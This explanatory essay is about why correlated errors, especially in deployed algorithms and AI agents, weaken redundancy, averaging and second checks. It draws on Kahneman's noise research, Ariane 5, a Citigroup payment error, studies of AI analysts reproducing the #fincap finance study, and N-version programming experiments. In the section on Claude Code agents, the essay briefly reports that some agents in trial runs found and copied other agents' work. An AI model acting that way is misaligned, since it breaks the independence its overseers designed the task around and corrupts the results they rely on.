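# Systematic machine errors and random human errors: why correlated mistakes in deployed algorithms are a different risk

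## Random error, systematic error and the limits of a second check

Random errors in a series of judgments, measurements or decisions vary between cases or people with no common direction, so many of them tend to cancel out. For example, one clerk may count a box of stock one short and the next may count one too many. A systematic error recurs in the same way whenever the same conditions occur. A till with too high a tax rate for children's shoes overcharges every customer who buys a pair until somebody corrects the rate.

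The distinction matters more in practice as companies hand decisions on prices, loans, payments and security to software. Organisations have long protected themselves against human mistakes with second signatures, averages of several estimates and spare staff. Engineers call this redundancy, which means that more than one person, component or program can do or check the same job. It works to the extent that mistakes are independent, meaning that one checker is just as likely to make a mistake whether or not another has made it. Errors are correlated when several decision-makers, or several decisions, go wrong together more often than they would by chance.

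Correlated errors need not all be in one direction. Suppose two house valuers consult the same out-of-date property register. They will overvalue some houses and undervalue others, with no overall bias across a year. But they will be wrong about the same houses, so a lender who compares their figures learns very little when they agree.

Algorithms can produce correlated errors in at least three ways. A single model can repeat one mistake across thousands of cases inside one firm, so that losses that look separate have the same cause. Many firms can use the same model or buy the same score from one vendor, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture, and a person whom one firm wrongly refuses may then be wrongly refused by the next. Models built by different companies can also make similar errors because the builders used the same data or training methods. A firm that buys a second model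 to check its first is then less likely to catch the first model's errors than if the two were independent.

### Bias and noise

Psychologists call systematic error bias and random error noise. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an extract from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's 2021 book *Noise*, describes teams of five at a shooting range, each team sharing one rifle. A biased team's shots land close together but well away from the bull's-eye, perhaps because the gunsight is bent, while a noisy team's shots scatter widely around the centre. In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman explains that the mean squared error equals the bias squared plus the noise squared. If a group of forecasters runs 6 units too high on average, with a standard deviation of 8 around that average, the mean squared error is 36 + 64 = 100. Averaging many independent forecasts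 can shrink the 64 towards zero but leaves the 36 unchanged.

Noise among professionals is large. In *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, a McKinsey Quarterly interview with Kahneman and Olivier Sibony, Sibony describes a test in which analysts at an investment firm all valued the same company from the same accounts. On average, any two analysts' valuations differed by 44%. Kahneman and colleagues cite a study of American asylum cases, randomly assigned to judges, in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another admitted 88%.

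In their shooting-range example, the back of a target shows how widely the shots scatter but, because the bull's-eye is hidden, not whether they are off-centre. An organisation can likewise detect noise without knowing the right answers, by giving two people the same file, but it cannot detect bias this way. Sibony says in the interview that an algorithm removes noise, because it returns the same judgment until someone changes it, but may introduce a systematic bias, for instance from the human judgments it was trained on. He thinks such algorithms should be corrected rather than rejected, which is reasonable where the firm can measure the bias. But the firm has also lost a warning sign, because managers could tell from a disagreement between two analysts, wasteful as it was, that at least one of them was wrong.

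Bias in Kahneman's sense is an average error, so it can be zero even when a model makes systematic errors. A pricing model that always overvalues riverside houses by $10,000 and always undervalues hillside houses by the same amount has no bias over a portfolio with equal numbers of each, although every one of its errors will recur.

### How organisations absorb human error

Averaging is the simplest protection against random error, but even people have to take care to keep their judgments independent. In the McKinsey interview, Sibony advises having each person write down a judgment before anyone speaks. If the boss announces a forecast first, the others drift towards it, and averaging the forecasts then removes less of the error.

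The case for a two-person check, which requires a second person to approve an action before it takes effect, rests on multiplying probabilities. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of redundancy in aviation, applies the same reasoning to engineered components. If one component has a probability of 0.0001 of failing over some period, and a second, independent component can do its work, the probability that both fail is 0.0001 squared, or 0.00000001. Engineers value this calculation because no laboratory could run a test long enough to demonstrate such a low probability directly. The calculation is valid only if the two components fail independently.

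People add two protections that an exact duplicate lacks, because they differ from one another and they improvise. *Robust human organizations* (2019), an AIhub article by Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, reviews research on organisations that run dangerous systems with very few accidents. Such organisations hire people with unusual training, rotate them between jobs and hold adversarial reviews, so that staff weigh competing explanations of an odd event. Their teams rehearse responses to surprise, and any member may raise an alarm and halt operations. As a result, when everybody receives the same wrong instruction, they do not all make the same mistake, because somebody queries it and somebody else works around it. Downer cites the Apollo 13 astronauts, who rebuilt parts of their damaged spacecraft's systems in flight, as backups of a kind that no designer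 could have specified in advance. He also notes that people are poor at watching a stable system for a rare failure, because the work is dull and gives them no practice for the moment when they must act.

### The arithmetic of averaging

A short formula shows how much of this protection correlation removes. Let N people, or N programs, each estimate the same quantity. Each error has variance σ² (the standard deviation σ is the typical size of an error), and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they move exactly together. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, each of the latter equal to ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

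σ²[(1 − ρ)/N + ρ]

The first term inside the brackets shrinks as N grows. The second does not contain N, so ρσ² is an error floor, the part of the total error that remains however many similar decision-makers the organisation adds. If σ = 10 and N = 100, the average of independent errors has a standard deviation of 1. With a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 100 × (0.007 + 0.3) = 30.7 and the standard deviation is about 5.5.

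| Number of estimates averaged | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 6.1 | 10 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 5.5 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 10 |

*Standard deviation of the average when each estimate has a standard deviation of 10.*

At ρ = 0.3, the first ten estimates give nearly all the benefit of a thousand, and a hundred are worth about 3.3 independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed more generally that when sources' errors follow a joint probability distribution, a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and the value of each further source can fall very quickly. The last column of the table shows that a hundred identical copies of a program that always gives the same output for the same input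 are exactly as good as one.

The formula does not include bias. If all the estimates share an average error b, the mean squared error of their average is b² plus the variance above, and changing N or ρ does not reduce b².

The same reasoning applies to one model over many cases, where the total error is usually what matters. Suppose a firm makes 10,000 decisions, each with an error whose standard deviation is $100. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of $10,000. If one fault moves all the decisions together, the standard deviation of the total is $1 million. Individual decisions are equally good in both cases, so an audit that samples decisions one at a time and reports the average size of the error will not distinguish between them.

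### What a second and a third checker add

If each checker misses 5% of errors and the checkers are independent, two checkers will both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of errors, and three will all miss about 0.01%.

Now let a fifth of each checker's misses have a shared cause that affects every checker at once: a misleading screen, a wrong reference list, a gap in the training course that all of them took. The shared cause accounts for 1 percentage point of the 5, and the other 4 points remain independent. To a close approximation, two checkers then both miss

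0.01 + (0.04 × 0.04) = 0.0116, or about 1.2%.

| Checkers | Errors missed by all, per 10,000, if independent | With a fifth of misses from a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | 25 | 116 |
| 3 | 1 | 101 |

A third checker lowers the figure from 1.2% to just above 1%, and no number of extra checkers can bring it below 1%. Reducing the shared cause from a fifth of misses to a tenth helps more, because two checkers then let through about 0.7%. The misses that extra checkers cannot remove are called common-cause failures, in which several supposedly separate safeguards fail for one shared reason.

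Downer collects cases from aerospace. On a Lockheed L-1011 airliner with three engines, the same maintenance staff checked all three and refitted the oil lines on each without the rings that prevent leaks; several engines then failed on one flight. Airlines that want to fly twin-engined aircraft across wide oceans must now have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine. The European rocket Ariane 5 carried an identical backup guidance computer on its first flight in June 1996. The software produced a number too large for the system to handle, which shut down both computers within milliseconds, and the rocket broke up less than a minute after launch. The backup would have protected against a loose wire or a damaged chip, but not against an error in the software that both computers ran.

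Human checkers can also become less careful because they know someone else is checking. Downer reports an argument by the political scientist Scott Sagan that two people responsible for one task may each assume that the other will make up for any lapse, which Sagan calls social shirking. Requiring a second signature can therefore make the first signatory less careful, so that the two people's misses are linked even though nothing in the screen or their training connects them.

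A two-person check failed to stop a mistaken credit at Citigroup, the American bank, in April 2024, but a third employee caught it after it posted. The Financial Times made the error public in February 2025, drawing on an internal account and people familiar with the matter. According to *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), The Irish Times' full reprint of that report, a screen for possible sanctions violations stopped four payments totalling $280 on their way to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared the payments, but they remained stuck in its system, so its technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand in a rarely used backup program. The program's amount field came filled with 15 zeros, which the user had to delete. The employee did not delete them, a second official assigned to check the transaction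 missed the mistake, and Citigroup credited the account with $81 trillion. Ninety minutes after the posting, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. Citigroup reversed the entry several hours later.

No money left the bank. In *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025), Citigroup said that a payment of that size could not have gone out, that its detective controls had found the error promptly, and that its preventative controls would have stopped any funds from leaving. The bank had ten near misses of $1 billion or more that year, down from 13 the year before, so this one was unusual only in its size.

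A shared cause for the two misses is plausible but unproven, because The Irish Times traces the faulty entry to the awkward screen and gives no reason for the checker's oversight. The third employee caught the mistake while looking at balances rather than the payment form, and the figure that two people had passed was conspicuous there. Engineers would call this functional diversity, in which redundant elements work from different inputs, as when an aircraft measures its altitude by air pressure and by radar. A third person re-reading the same form might have added little, for the reason given in the table above.

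### Where people err together and machines vary

Human errors are correlated too, sometimes strongly, and machine errors are not always perfectly correlated. In the McKinsey interview, Sibony illustrates bias with a group of people forecasting how long it will take to redecorate a kitchen. Their forecasts differ, but nearly all are too low, and averaging them gives a precise figure that is still too low. Staff who learned from the same manual share its mistakes, and Downer observes that engineers from similar professional backgrounds tend to arrive at similar designs when given a problem in the same terms. Still, the errors of a human team are rarely as correlated as in the last column of the first table, which describes copies of a fixed program.

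Language models complicate the view that machine errors are systematic. They produce text one fragment at a time, usually drawing each fragment at random from a set of weighted possibilities, so the same question can bring different answers. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue that human mistakes cluster at the edge of a person's knowledge, where one slip in calculus predicts another, that they vary with fatigue, and that people who make them will often admit to not knowing. Language models' mistakes, they argue, appear at seemingly random points and are spread more evenly across subjects, and the models are as confident in wrong answers as in right ones. This seems at first to reverse the usual contrast between systematic machine errors and random human ones. Society's methods for catching errors, such as double-entry bookkeeping and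 rotating casino dealers, developed around human patterns of error, and Schneier and Sanders conclude that machine mistakes need new methods as well.

Their essay argues from experience and offers no measurements. They also concede many similarities between models and people, such as that small changes in the wording of a question sway both models and poll respondents. But their central observation matters to anyone who designs a check. A supervisor can predict where a trainee will go wrong and look there, and can treat the trainee's hesitation as a warning. The supervisor has neither guide when errors are spread thinly and stated confidently.

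Errors can be scattered across subjects with no visible pattern and still recur whenever the same question comes up. A printed table of logarithms may have misprints on pages 12, 57 and 140, with no pattern that a reader could guess, but every copy from that printing has them in the same places. Copies of a language model likewise share the same internal numbers, so they assign the same probabilities to the possible answers to a given question. Each copy draws its answer at random, which makes their errors less correlated but not independent. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering wrongly on a tenth of questions, which have no visible theme, and a 1% chance on the rest. It errs on 9.9% of questions overall. If the errors of two copies were independent, both would be wrong on about 1% of questions, but here both are wrong on 8.1%.

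Real models make persistent errors of this kind. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, took a model's most favoured answer to each of a set of science and trivia questions, then drew 15 more answers at random. They called an error self-consistent when all 16 answers had the same meaning and were wrong. Across nine models from two families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), larger models made far fewer errors that varied between answers, but the frequency of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Detectors that look for disagreement among a model's answers could not find the self-consistent errors. On one model and one set of questions, such a detector scored 0.88 for varying errors and 0.46 for self-consistent ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. These models date from 2024 and are small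 by current standards, so the finding concerns a trend with size within that generation.

Newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested how this affects their mistakes. The tests used Qwen3, a family of models with public weights whose reasoning can be switched on or off while everything else stays the same. Althoubi drew eight answers to every question and calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match. With reasoning on, that probability rose in all ten comparisons, which covered five tests and two sizes of model. For the smaller model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on a set of mathematics problems and from 0.65 to 0.77 on a science test with four options per question. If wrong answers on the science test were spread evenly over the three wrong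 options, two would match only a third of the time. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, and the share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. Because errors became both rarer and more alike, the overall benefit of taking a majority vote stayed roughly the same in Althoubi's data.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the other side. It splits the errors of several models into bias and variance question by question, so consistent mistakes in opposite directions cannot offset each other across questions, as they can with the riverside and hillside houses. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. On long and difficult tasks, then, a machine's failures can look more like random human error than systematic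 error. This is compatible with Althoubi's result, because Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Hägele and colleagues mainly compared long stretches of reasoning with short ones. When they allowed models a larger budget for reasoning, the share of variance fell slightly in most of them.

Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combining the replies, though people would not tolerate such repeated questioning. Hägele and colleagues measured the effect of a similar method. When they averaged E answers from one model, o4-mini, to the same science question, the variance fell in proportion to 1/E, as expected for independent errors, but the bias did not change. Repetition therefore reduces the effect of a model's random errors but not of its systematic ones. It also works only when the model can try again, and a model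 that has already sent a payment or placed an order usually cannot undo it.

A second model of a different make has a better chance of catching errors that repetition misses. Tan and colleagues found that on the questions where one mid-sized model, Qwen2.5-14B, made self-consistent errors, a larger model from another developer, Llama3.1-70B, consistently made the same errors only 9.6% of the time. That is one pair of models, and some of the gap may reflect the larger model's greater accuracy. Engineers use the term diversity for building redundant parts to different designs in the hope that they will fail at different times. Downer reports that in experiments, different designs were safer than identical ones, but less safe than they would have been if they had failed independently.

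## One dataset, 164 research teams and 158 AI runs

Copies of one language model share many of their errors, so repeated runs on one task should resemble one another more than different people's work does, and they may all err in the same direction. Finance offers an unusually direct test because a large human comparison group already existed. In the Finance Crowd Analysis Project (#fincap), 164 research teams independently tested the same six hypotheses on the same 720 million trades in EURO STOXX 50 index futures, contracts whose value follows an index of large eurozone companies. Albert Menkveld of Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and colleagues published the results in 2024 as *Nonstandard Errors*. A standard error measures the uncertainty that comes from having only a sample of data. Menkveld and colleagues used "nonstandard error" for the additional uncertainty that comes from researchers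 making different choices where a question leaves room for them.

Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, gave the same task to an AI agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and collected 158 sets of estimates.

### The six hypotheses and the AI agent

Each hypothesis states that some feature of the market did not change over time. For each one, a team chose a measure, estimated its average yearly change in per cent and reported a standard error. The features were:

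1. market efficiency, or how closely prices follow a random walk;
2. the realised spread on market orders, roughly the gross profit of the traders who supply the standing orders;
3. clients' share of trading volume, as opposed to trades that members of the exchange make for themselves;
4. the realised spread that clients pay;
5. the fraction of client trades that use immediate orders, meaning orders that execute at once against a standing order;
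6. clients' gross trading revenue relative to their trading volume.

Clients' share of volume and their use of immediate orders are simple to measure, because the data label each trade for both. The other four require more judgment. For instance, a team studying market efficiency must first decide how to measure it.

Confidentiality rules prevented Huang and colleagues from sending the trades to an outside model. Their agent instead received the human teams' instructions, a description of the data and ten sample lines. It wrote a Python program, which the researchers ran on their own computer. If the program crashed or left an estimate missing, the agent received the error message and revised the code, up to eight times. All 158 runs used the same model and prompt, so they differed only because the model draws its output at random.

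GPT-5.2's training data might have included text about #fincap. Huang and colleagues gave the model the first halves of passages from the 2024 paper, and it could not reproduce the rest. This does not rule out exposure, but they argue that any exposure would have made the AI's choices more like the human ones, so the measured differences between them would be too small.

The #fincap organisers had listed the main decision forks, the points at which a researcher must choose among several accepted options. Market efficiency has seven forks, which give 2 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 1,440 possible paths. Human teams reported their own choices in a survey. For the AI runs, GPT-5.2 read each program in a separate call and assigned it one option at every fork. It had instructions to pick the closest listed option even where the evidence was weak, which may make the runs look more alike than they were.

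### What the humans and the AI runs reported

The table gives the median estimate and the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the estimates.

| Yearly change in | Median, humans | Median, AI | Interquartile range, humans | Interquartile range, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −1.1 | −0.2 | 6.7 | 4.2 |
| Realised spread | 0.0 | −0.2 | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Clients' share of volume | −3.3 | −3.7 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
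| Clients' realised spread | 0.1 | −0.8 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Clients' immediate orders | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4.1 |
| Clients' trading revenue | 0.0 | 1.0 | 21.4 | 4.5 |

*Estimates as reported, in per cent per year.*

Huang and colleagues used the Anderson–Darling test, which takes account of differences in the tails as well as the centre, to check whether the two groups' results could plausibly come from the same distribution. They rejected that possibility for every hypothesis except the realised spread on market orders.

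The interquartile range of the AI estimates was smaller than that of the human estimates for three hypotheses, equal for one and larger for two. On clients' immediate orders, a tenth of the AI runs reported a rise of 120% a year or more, against 1% for the equivalent human teams. This may be because the label for immediate orders exists only from November 2009, as noted in the instructions. A program that treated every earlier trade as non-immediate would find a huge rise.

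To isolate the effect of the listed choices, Huang and colleagues also recalculated every estimate using the listed path closest to the one the team or agent had taken. This made the difference in spread much larger.

| Yearly change in | Median, humans | Median, AI | Interquartile range, humans | Interquartile range, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −4.8 | 3.5 | 28.2 | 3.5 |
| Realised spread | 0.5 | 0.5 | 354.1 | 9.1 |
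| Clients' share of volume | −3.3 | −3.8 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| Clients' realised spread | 0.5 | 2.6 | 15.4 | 6.4 |
| Clients' immediate orders | −0.6 | −0.5 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Clients' trading revenue | −4.4 | 0.1 | 60,228 | 9.0 |

*Estimates recalculated along the nearest listed path, in per cent per year.*

On the two simple measures, the AI estimates have nearly the same median as the human ones and almost no spread. On three of the four complex measures, the AI estimates vary less than the human ones and have a different median. For market efficiency, the two medians have opposite signs.

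These recalculated figures probably exaggerate the human spread. Huang and colleagues suggest that teams may have adjusted their treatment of outliers to remove absurd results, and the recalculation cannot reproduce this. The recalculation also removes the AI's programming errors, because it runs a correct version of whatever method the AI attempted. There is therefore strong evidence that the AI runs used fewer different methods, but weaker evidence that their final answers varied less.

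### How a shared choice becomes a systematic difference

The choices for market efficiency show how closely the AI runs clustered. The last column pools 620 runs from GPT-5.2 and three earlier OpenAI models (o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1).

| Choice | Human teams | GPT-5.2 | Four OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep trades at the open and close | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Leave outliers untreated | 66% | 100% | 100% |
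| Analyse at daily frequency | 32% | 1% | 1% |
| Fit a straight-line trend | 36% | 100% | 71% |
| Average the relative changes | 58% | 0% | 27% |
| Use a variance ratio to measure efficiency | 63% | 71% | 71% |

The choice of trend model contributed most to the shift in the median for market efficiency. Suppose a measure alternates daily between 100 and 110, so it has no trend. A straight line fitted to the values is flat. But the daily changes are +10% and −9.1%, which average +0.45%, and multiplying by 250 trading days gives a rise of about 114% a year. One competent analyst can therefore report no change while another, using the same data, reports that the measure more than doubled.

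In the recalculated estimates for market efficiency, the median was 2.83 percentage points lower for paths that used relative changes than for other paths. Huang and colleagues multiplied this difference by the 58-percentage-point gap between how often AI runs and human teams chose that method, which gave a contribution of about 1.6 points. The figure is an association rather than a measured effect because choices at different forks are correlated. The correlation was stronger among the AI runs, so an agent's choice at one fork predicted its other choices better than a human team's did.

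If a bank gave this question to ten human analysts, about six would average relative changes and most of the others would fit a line. The bank could tell from their disagreement that the method matters. Ten runs of GPT-5.2 would all fit a line, so the bank couldn't tell from averaging or comparing them that there had been a choice of method.

The check on other models supports part of this finding. Of the 620 runs, none treated outliers and only seven used daily data. The choice of trend model varied more. Of the 462 runs that did not use GPT-5.2, about 37% averaged relative changes, which is nearer to the human 58% than to GPT-5.2's zero. A firm that moved all its work from the older models to GPT-5.2 would have lost most of its variety in this choice, which was the most consequential one. All four models come from one developer, so the check cannot show whether other companies' models make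 similar choices.

Some of the uniformity may come from the set-up. The prompt included instructions to compute the measures month by month and not to combine the data files, which may have steered the agent away from daily analysis. The agent also never saw the full data, so it could not notice an outlier before writing its program. In discussion slides on *AI “Errors”*, O’Donovan (2026) asks whether the problem lies in the model or the prompt, and proposes testing agents that must discuss outliers and sampling frequency before they choose.

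### Error as departure from human practice

Nobody knows the true answers to the #fincap questions, so Huang and colleagues define an AI error as a systematic departure from what the human teams did. They take no position on which group was right, though they consider one departure an improvement.

Human estimates of the change in market efficiency have a long tail of declines. Menkveld, in a summary of *AI “Errors”* on his website, notes that the tail extends beyond −100,000% a year and that the AI estimates have no such tail. Huang and colleagues trace it to teams that averaged daily relative changes. They argue that compounding the average daily change understates the average change over a longer period, and that the AI runs avoided this bias by fitting a straight line.

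The bias they derive is downward only if successive changes tend to go in the same direction, because the average product of two successive ratios equals the product of their averages plus the covariance between them. In the example of 100 and 110, a fall follows every rise, so the bias is upward. For clients' share of volume, the recalculated human estimates have a long upper tail, with a tenth of them at 144% a year or more. The direction of the distortion evidently depends on the measure, but the human method is at fault in both cases.

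Weak human work does not seem to explain the gap. Eight teams ranked in the top quarter for the researchers' credentials, the reproducibility of their code and their peer reviews, and their medians were close to those of all the teams. O'Donovan points out, however, that eight teams are too few to be certain.

O'Donovan also objects that the study compares different people with repeated runs of one model, so the lower spread among the runs is partly automatic. He suggests that the closer human equivalent is occasion noise, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's term for the variation in one judge's decisions from day to day. This is a serious flaw for a scientist who wants to know how AI reasons, but the unequal comparison is the relevant one for an organisation that would replace a varied staff with one model.

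### One hundred and fifty Claude Code agents

AI agents also disagreed in a second study, which used another developer's models. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, ran 150 copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on ten years of trades and quotes for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of American shares. One hundred agents used the model Sonnet 4.6 and fifty used Opus 4.6. Unlike the GPT-5.2 agent, they could explore the data before choosing a method. Gao and Xiao kept each agent in a sealed workspace to keep the results independent, because some agents in trial runs had found and copied others' work.

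The agents split most sharply over whether daily trading volume had risen or fallen. Ninety measured volume in dollars and found growth of about 6.1% a year, while sixty counted shares and found a decline of about 4.6%. Both are correct, because SPY's price roughly doubled over the period. The choice between dollars and shares explained 95% of the variation in the estimates, and among agents that made the same choice, the interquartile range was 0.25 points or less. By contrast, all 150 agents found that the quoted bid–ask spread, which the instructions defined exactly, had narrowed.

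The two models also tended to use different methods. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, the tendency of one return to predict the next. All fifty Opus agents used a variance ratio, which compares the variability of returns over short and long periods. For the bid–ask spread, 90% of the Sonnet agents analysed the raw values, while 86% of the Opus agents took logarithms first. Using two models from the same developer can therefore add some diversity of method, although each model is fairly predictable by itself.

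Some habits were common to both studies. All 150 Claude Code agents fitted a straight-line trend, to either raw or logarithmic values, and none averaged relative changes. Gao and Xiao suspect that their instructions encouraged this by including a sample answer that reported an average yearly decline. Although the agents could inspect the data, 85% also did nothing about outliers. But 86% used daily data, which the OpenAI models almost never did, so the avoidance of daily data in the first study came from those models or that prompt and is not general to AI agents. More detailed comparisons would be unreliable because market efficiency is the only topic in both sets of hypotheses, and the markets differ.

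### Feedback that removes independence

Gao and Xiao then gave every agent two written reviews by AI models and asked it to revise its work. In response, 44% of the agents changed an estimate by more than half a percentage point. But the agents received different criticisms and revised their estimates in different directions, so the spread hardly changed. O'Donovan reports that four stages of peer review in #fincap reduced the human teams' interquartile range by 47%.

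In the last stage, every agent read the same five reports, which the AI reviewers had rated highest. The interquartile range then fell by 98% for the quoted spread and by 80% for price impact, which is how far trades move the price. It fell partly because agents abandoned their own measures. Of the 60 agents that had used one established measure of price impact, 58 switched to the measure used in most of the top reports.

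Reading the same reports did not always bring the agents into agreement. The five reports measured volume in different ways, and after reading them, 78 of the 90 agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. The overall spread stayed at 10.69 points. For market efficiency, the spread more than doubled because many agents adopted the variance ratio from the top reports but calculated it in two incompatible ways.

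Gao and Xiao conclude that the agents imitated the reports without judging whether a change of method was justified. The final estimates were often more alike, but there is no reason to think they were more accurate. The top reports acted as a common cause, like those that limit how much a second or third checker helps, because any mistake in them could now spread to agents that had worked independently. The AI reviewers' preferences may also have determined which reports reached the top, but Gao and Xiao did not test this.

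Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, argue that full agreement among AI analysts would be undesirable because the results would still depend on whatever option the models share, but no disagreement would reveal it. They propose using agents to list all the defensible choices in a study, check which are valid and run every combination. Across ten published studies, the share of valid combinations that agreed with the direction of the paper's main finding ranged from 22% to 100%. The method does not rely on agents happening to differ, but it can still miss an option that none of them lists.

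Users can also vary or steer the results through their choice of model and prompt. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), changing the model and the framing of the prompt produced estimates that ranged from negative to positive on the same data. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents given opposing prior beliefs often reached opposing conclusions. A firm that gave every agent the same slanted prompt would therefore push them all the same way. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) recommends running an analysis many times and with models from at least two providers. This guards against one model's biases but not against a fault in a shared prompt.

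### A comparison in which the medians agreed

The typical AI estimate does not always differ from the typical human one. Serafin Grundl asked three AI systems and 146 human research teams how DACA, an American immigration programme, affected full-time employment. RM Compare's *When AI Beats Economists* (2026) describes three successive tasks that gradually restricted the choice of methods. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists*, the AI systems and the humans generally had similar median estimates. The AI estimates varied substantially, but the human ones had wider tails.

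Grundl also asked three AI models to rank the submissions. All three put two OpenAI systems first and second, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 third and the human researchers last. Opus 4.6 was one of the reviewers and placed its own model's work third, so simple favouritism does not explain the order. But the three reviewers may all be biased towards the way AI systems write code and reports, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than agreement among three independent judges.

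## Independently written programs that fail on the same inputs

Nobody knew the right answers in the #fincap comparison, so Huang and colleagues could measure only how far the AI runs departed from human practice. Software engineers have firmer evidence about shared mistakes because they can run many programs on the same inputs and check every output against a trusted reference program. They did this in a large experiment with human programmers in the 1980s, and two groups of researchers ran similar experiments with AI in 2026.

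### Why a spare copy of software repeats the fault

Two identical pumps seldom break on the same day because each wears at its own pace, so a spare pump gives protection. Software does not wear out, but it fails when it receives an input that its programmers did not provide for, and an identical copy fails on that input in the same way. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) observed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that hardware designers could treat failures as independent because they attributed most of them to separate processes of decay and assumed that components shared no design faults.

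The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), reconstructed how the two identical guidance units on Ariane 5's first flight failed together, using radio data and memory recovered from the units. The main computer would switch to the standby unit if the active one failed. Both ran software that engineers had carried over almost unchanged from Ariane 4, including a routine for aligning the unit on the ground. The routine served no purpose after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, because on Ariane 4 this had allowed a quick restart after an interrupted countdown.

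Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after ignition began, the routine tried to convert a number related to that speed into a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767, and the number was too large. The standby unit shut down first. The active unit shut down for the same reason in the next 72-millisecond data cycle, so the main computer had nothing to switch to. The computer processed the active unit's error code as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limit, and the rocket turned so sharply that it broke up.

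Engineers had considered this type of error. They found seven variables that might cause it but protected only four, partly to keep the computer's workload under 80%. They believed the other three had either physical limits or a large margin of safety. The Board found no sign that anyone had checked this belief against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification.

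The specification also required a unit to shut down after any software error. That makes sense when a part is broken, but here it switched off two healthy units. The Inquiry Board blamed a culture "of only addressing random hardware failures". It recommended that sensors should never stop sending their best estimates, and that engineers should test real equipment with realistic flight data before every mission, since such a test would have exposed the fault on the ground.

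### Voting among programs with different authors

A third identical unit would not have saved Ariane 5. N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in 1978, uses different programs instead of copies. Separate teams write N programs to the same specification without consulting one another. The system runs all N programs on every input and uses the majority output. If each of three programs fails on one input in a thousand, independently of the others, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a million.

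By the mid-1980s, some safety systems ran two programs and compared their outputs. A disagreement revealed a fault, although there was no majority to show which program was wrong. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the Airbus A310, on which two programs controlled the slats and flaps. The system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. Swedish State Railways ran two programs in the Gothenburg area and turned the signals red if they disagreed. Neither system could detect a fault by comparison if both programs made the same mistake, because their outputs would agree.

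Some advocates went further, arguing that testers could compare two programs' outputs instead of working out the correct ones, and that each program could be less reliable than a program used alone would have to be. Someone suggested buying software by mail order from hobbyists. All these savings depended on separately written programs failing independently, which nobody had properly tested.

### Twenty-seven programmers and a million tests

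Knight and Leveson asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write the same program in Pascal. The program was part of an imaginary missile-defence system. It took simulated radar points, checked them against 15 mostly geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it.

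They then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from the reference program's. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 inputs with two or more failures.

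Some of the strongest correlations were between programs written at different universities. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program also failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on fewer than one in a thousand inputs overall, so if the two had failed independently, they would have shared fewer than one failure on average.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which occurred in two or more programs. One arose in checking whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer forgot the 180° case. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson blame gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical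 analysis rather than the specification, which an earlier project had used and which they had rewritten to remove its ambiguities.

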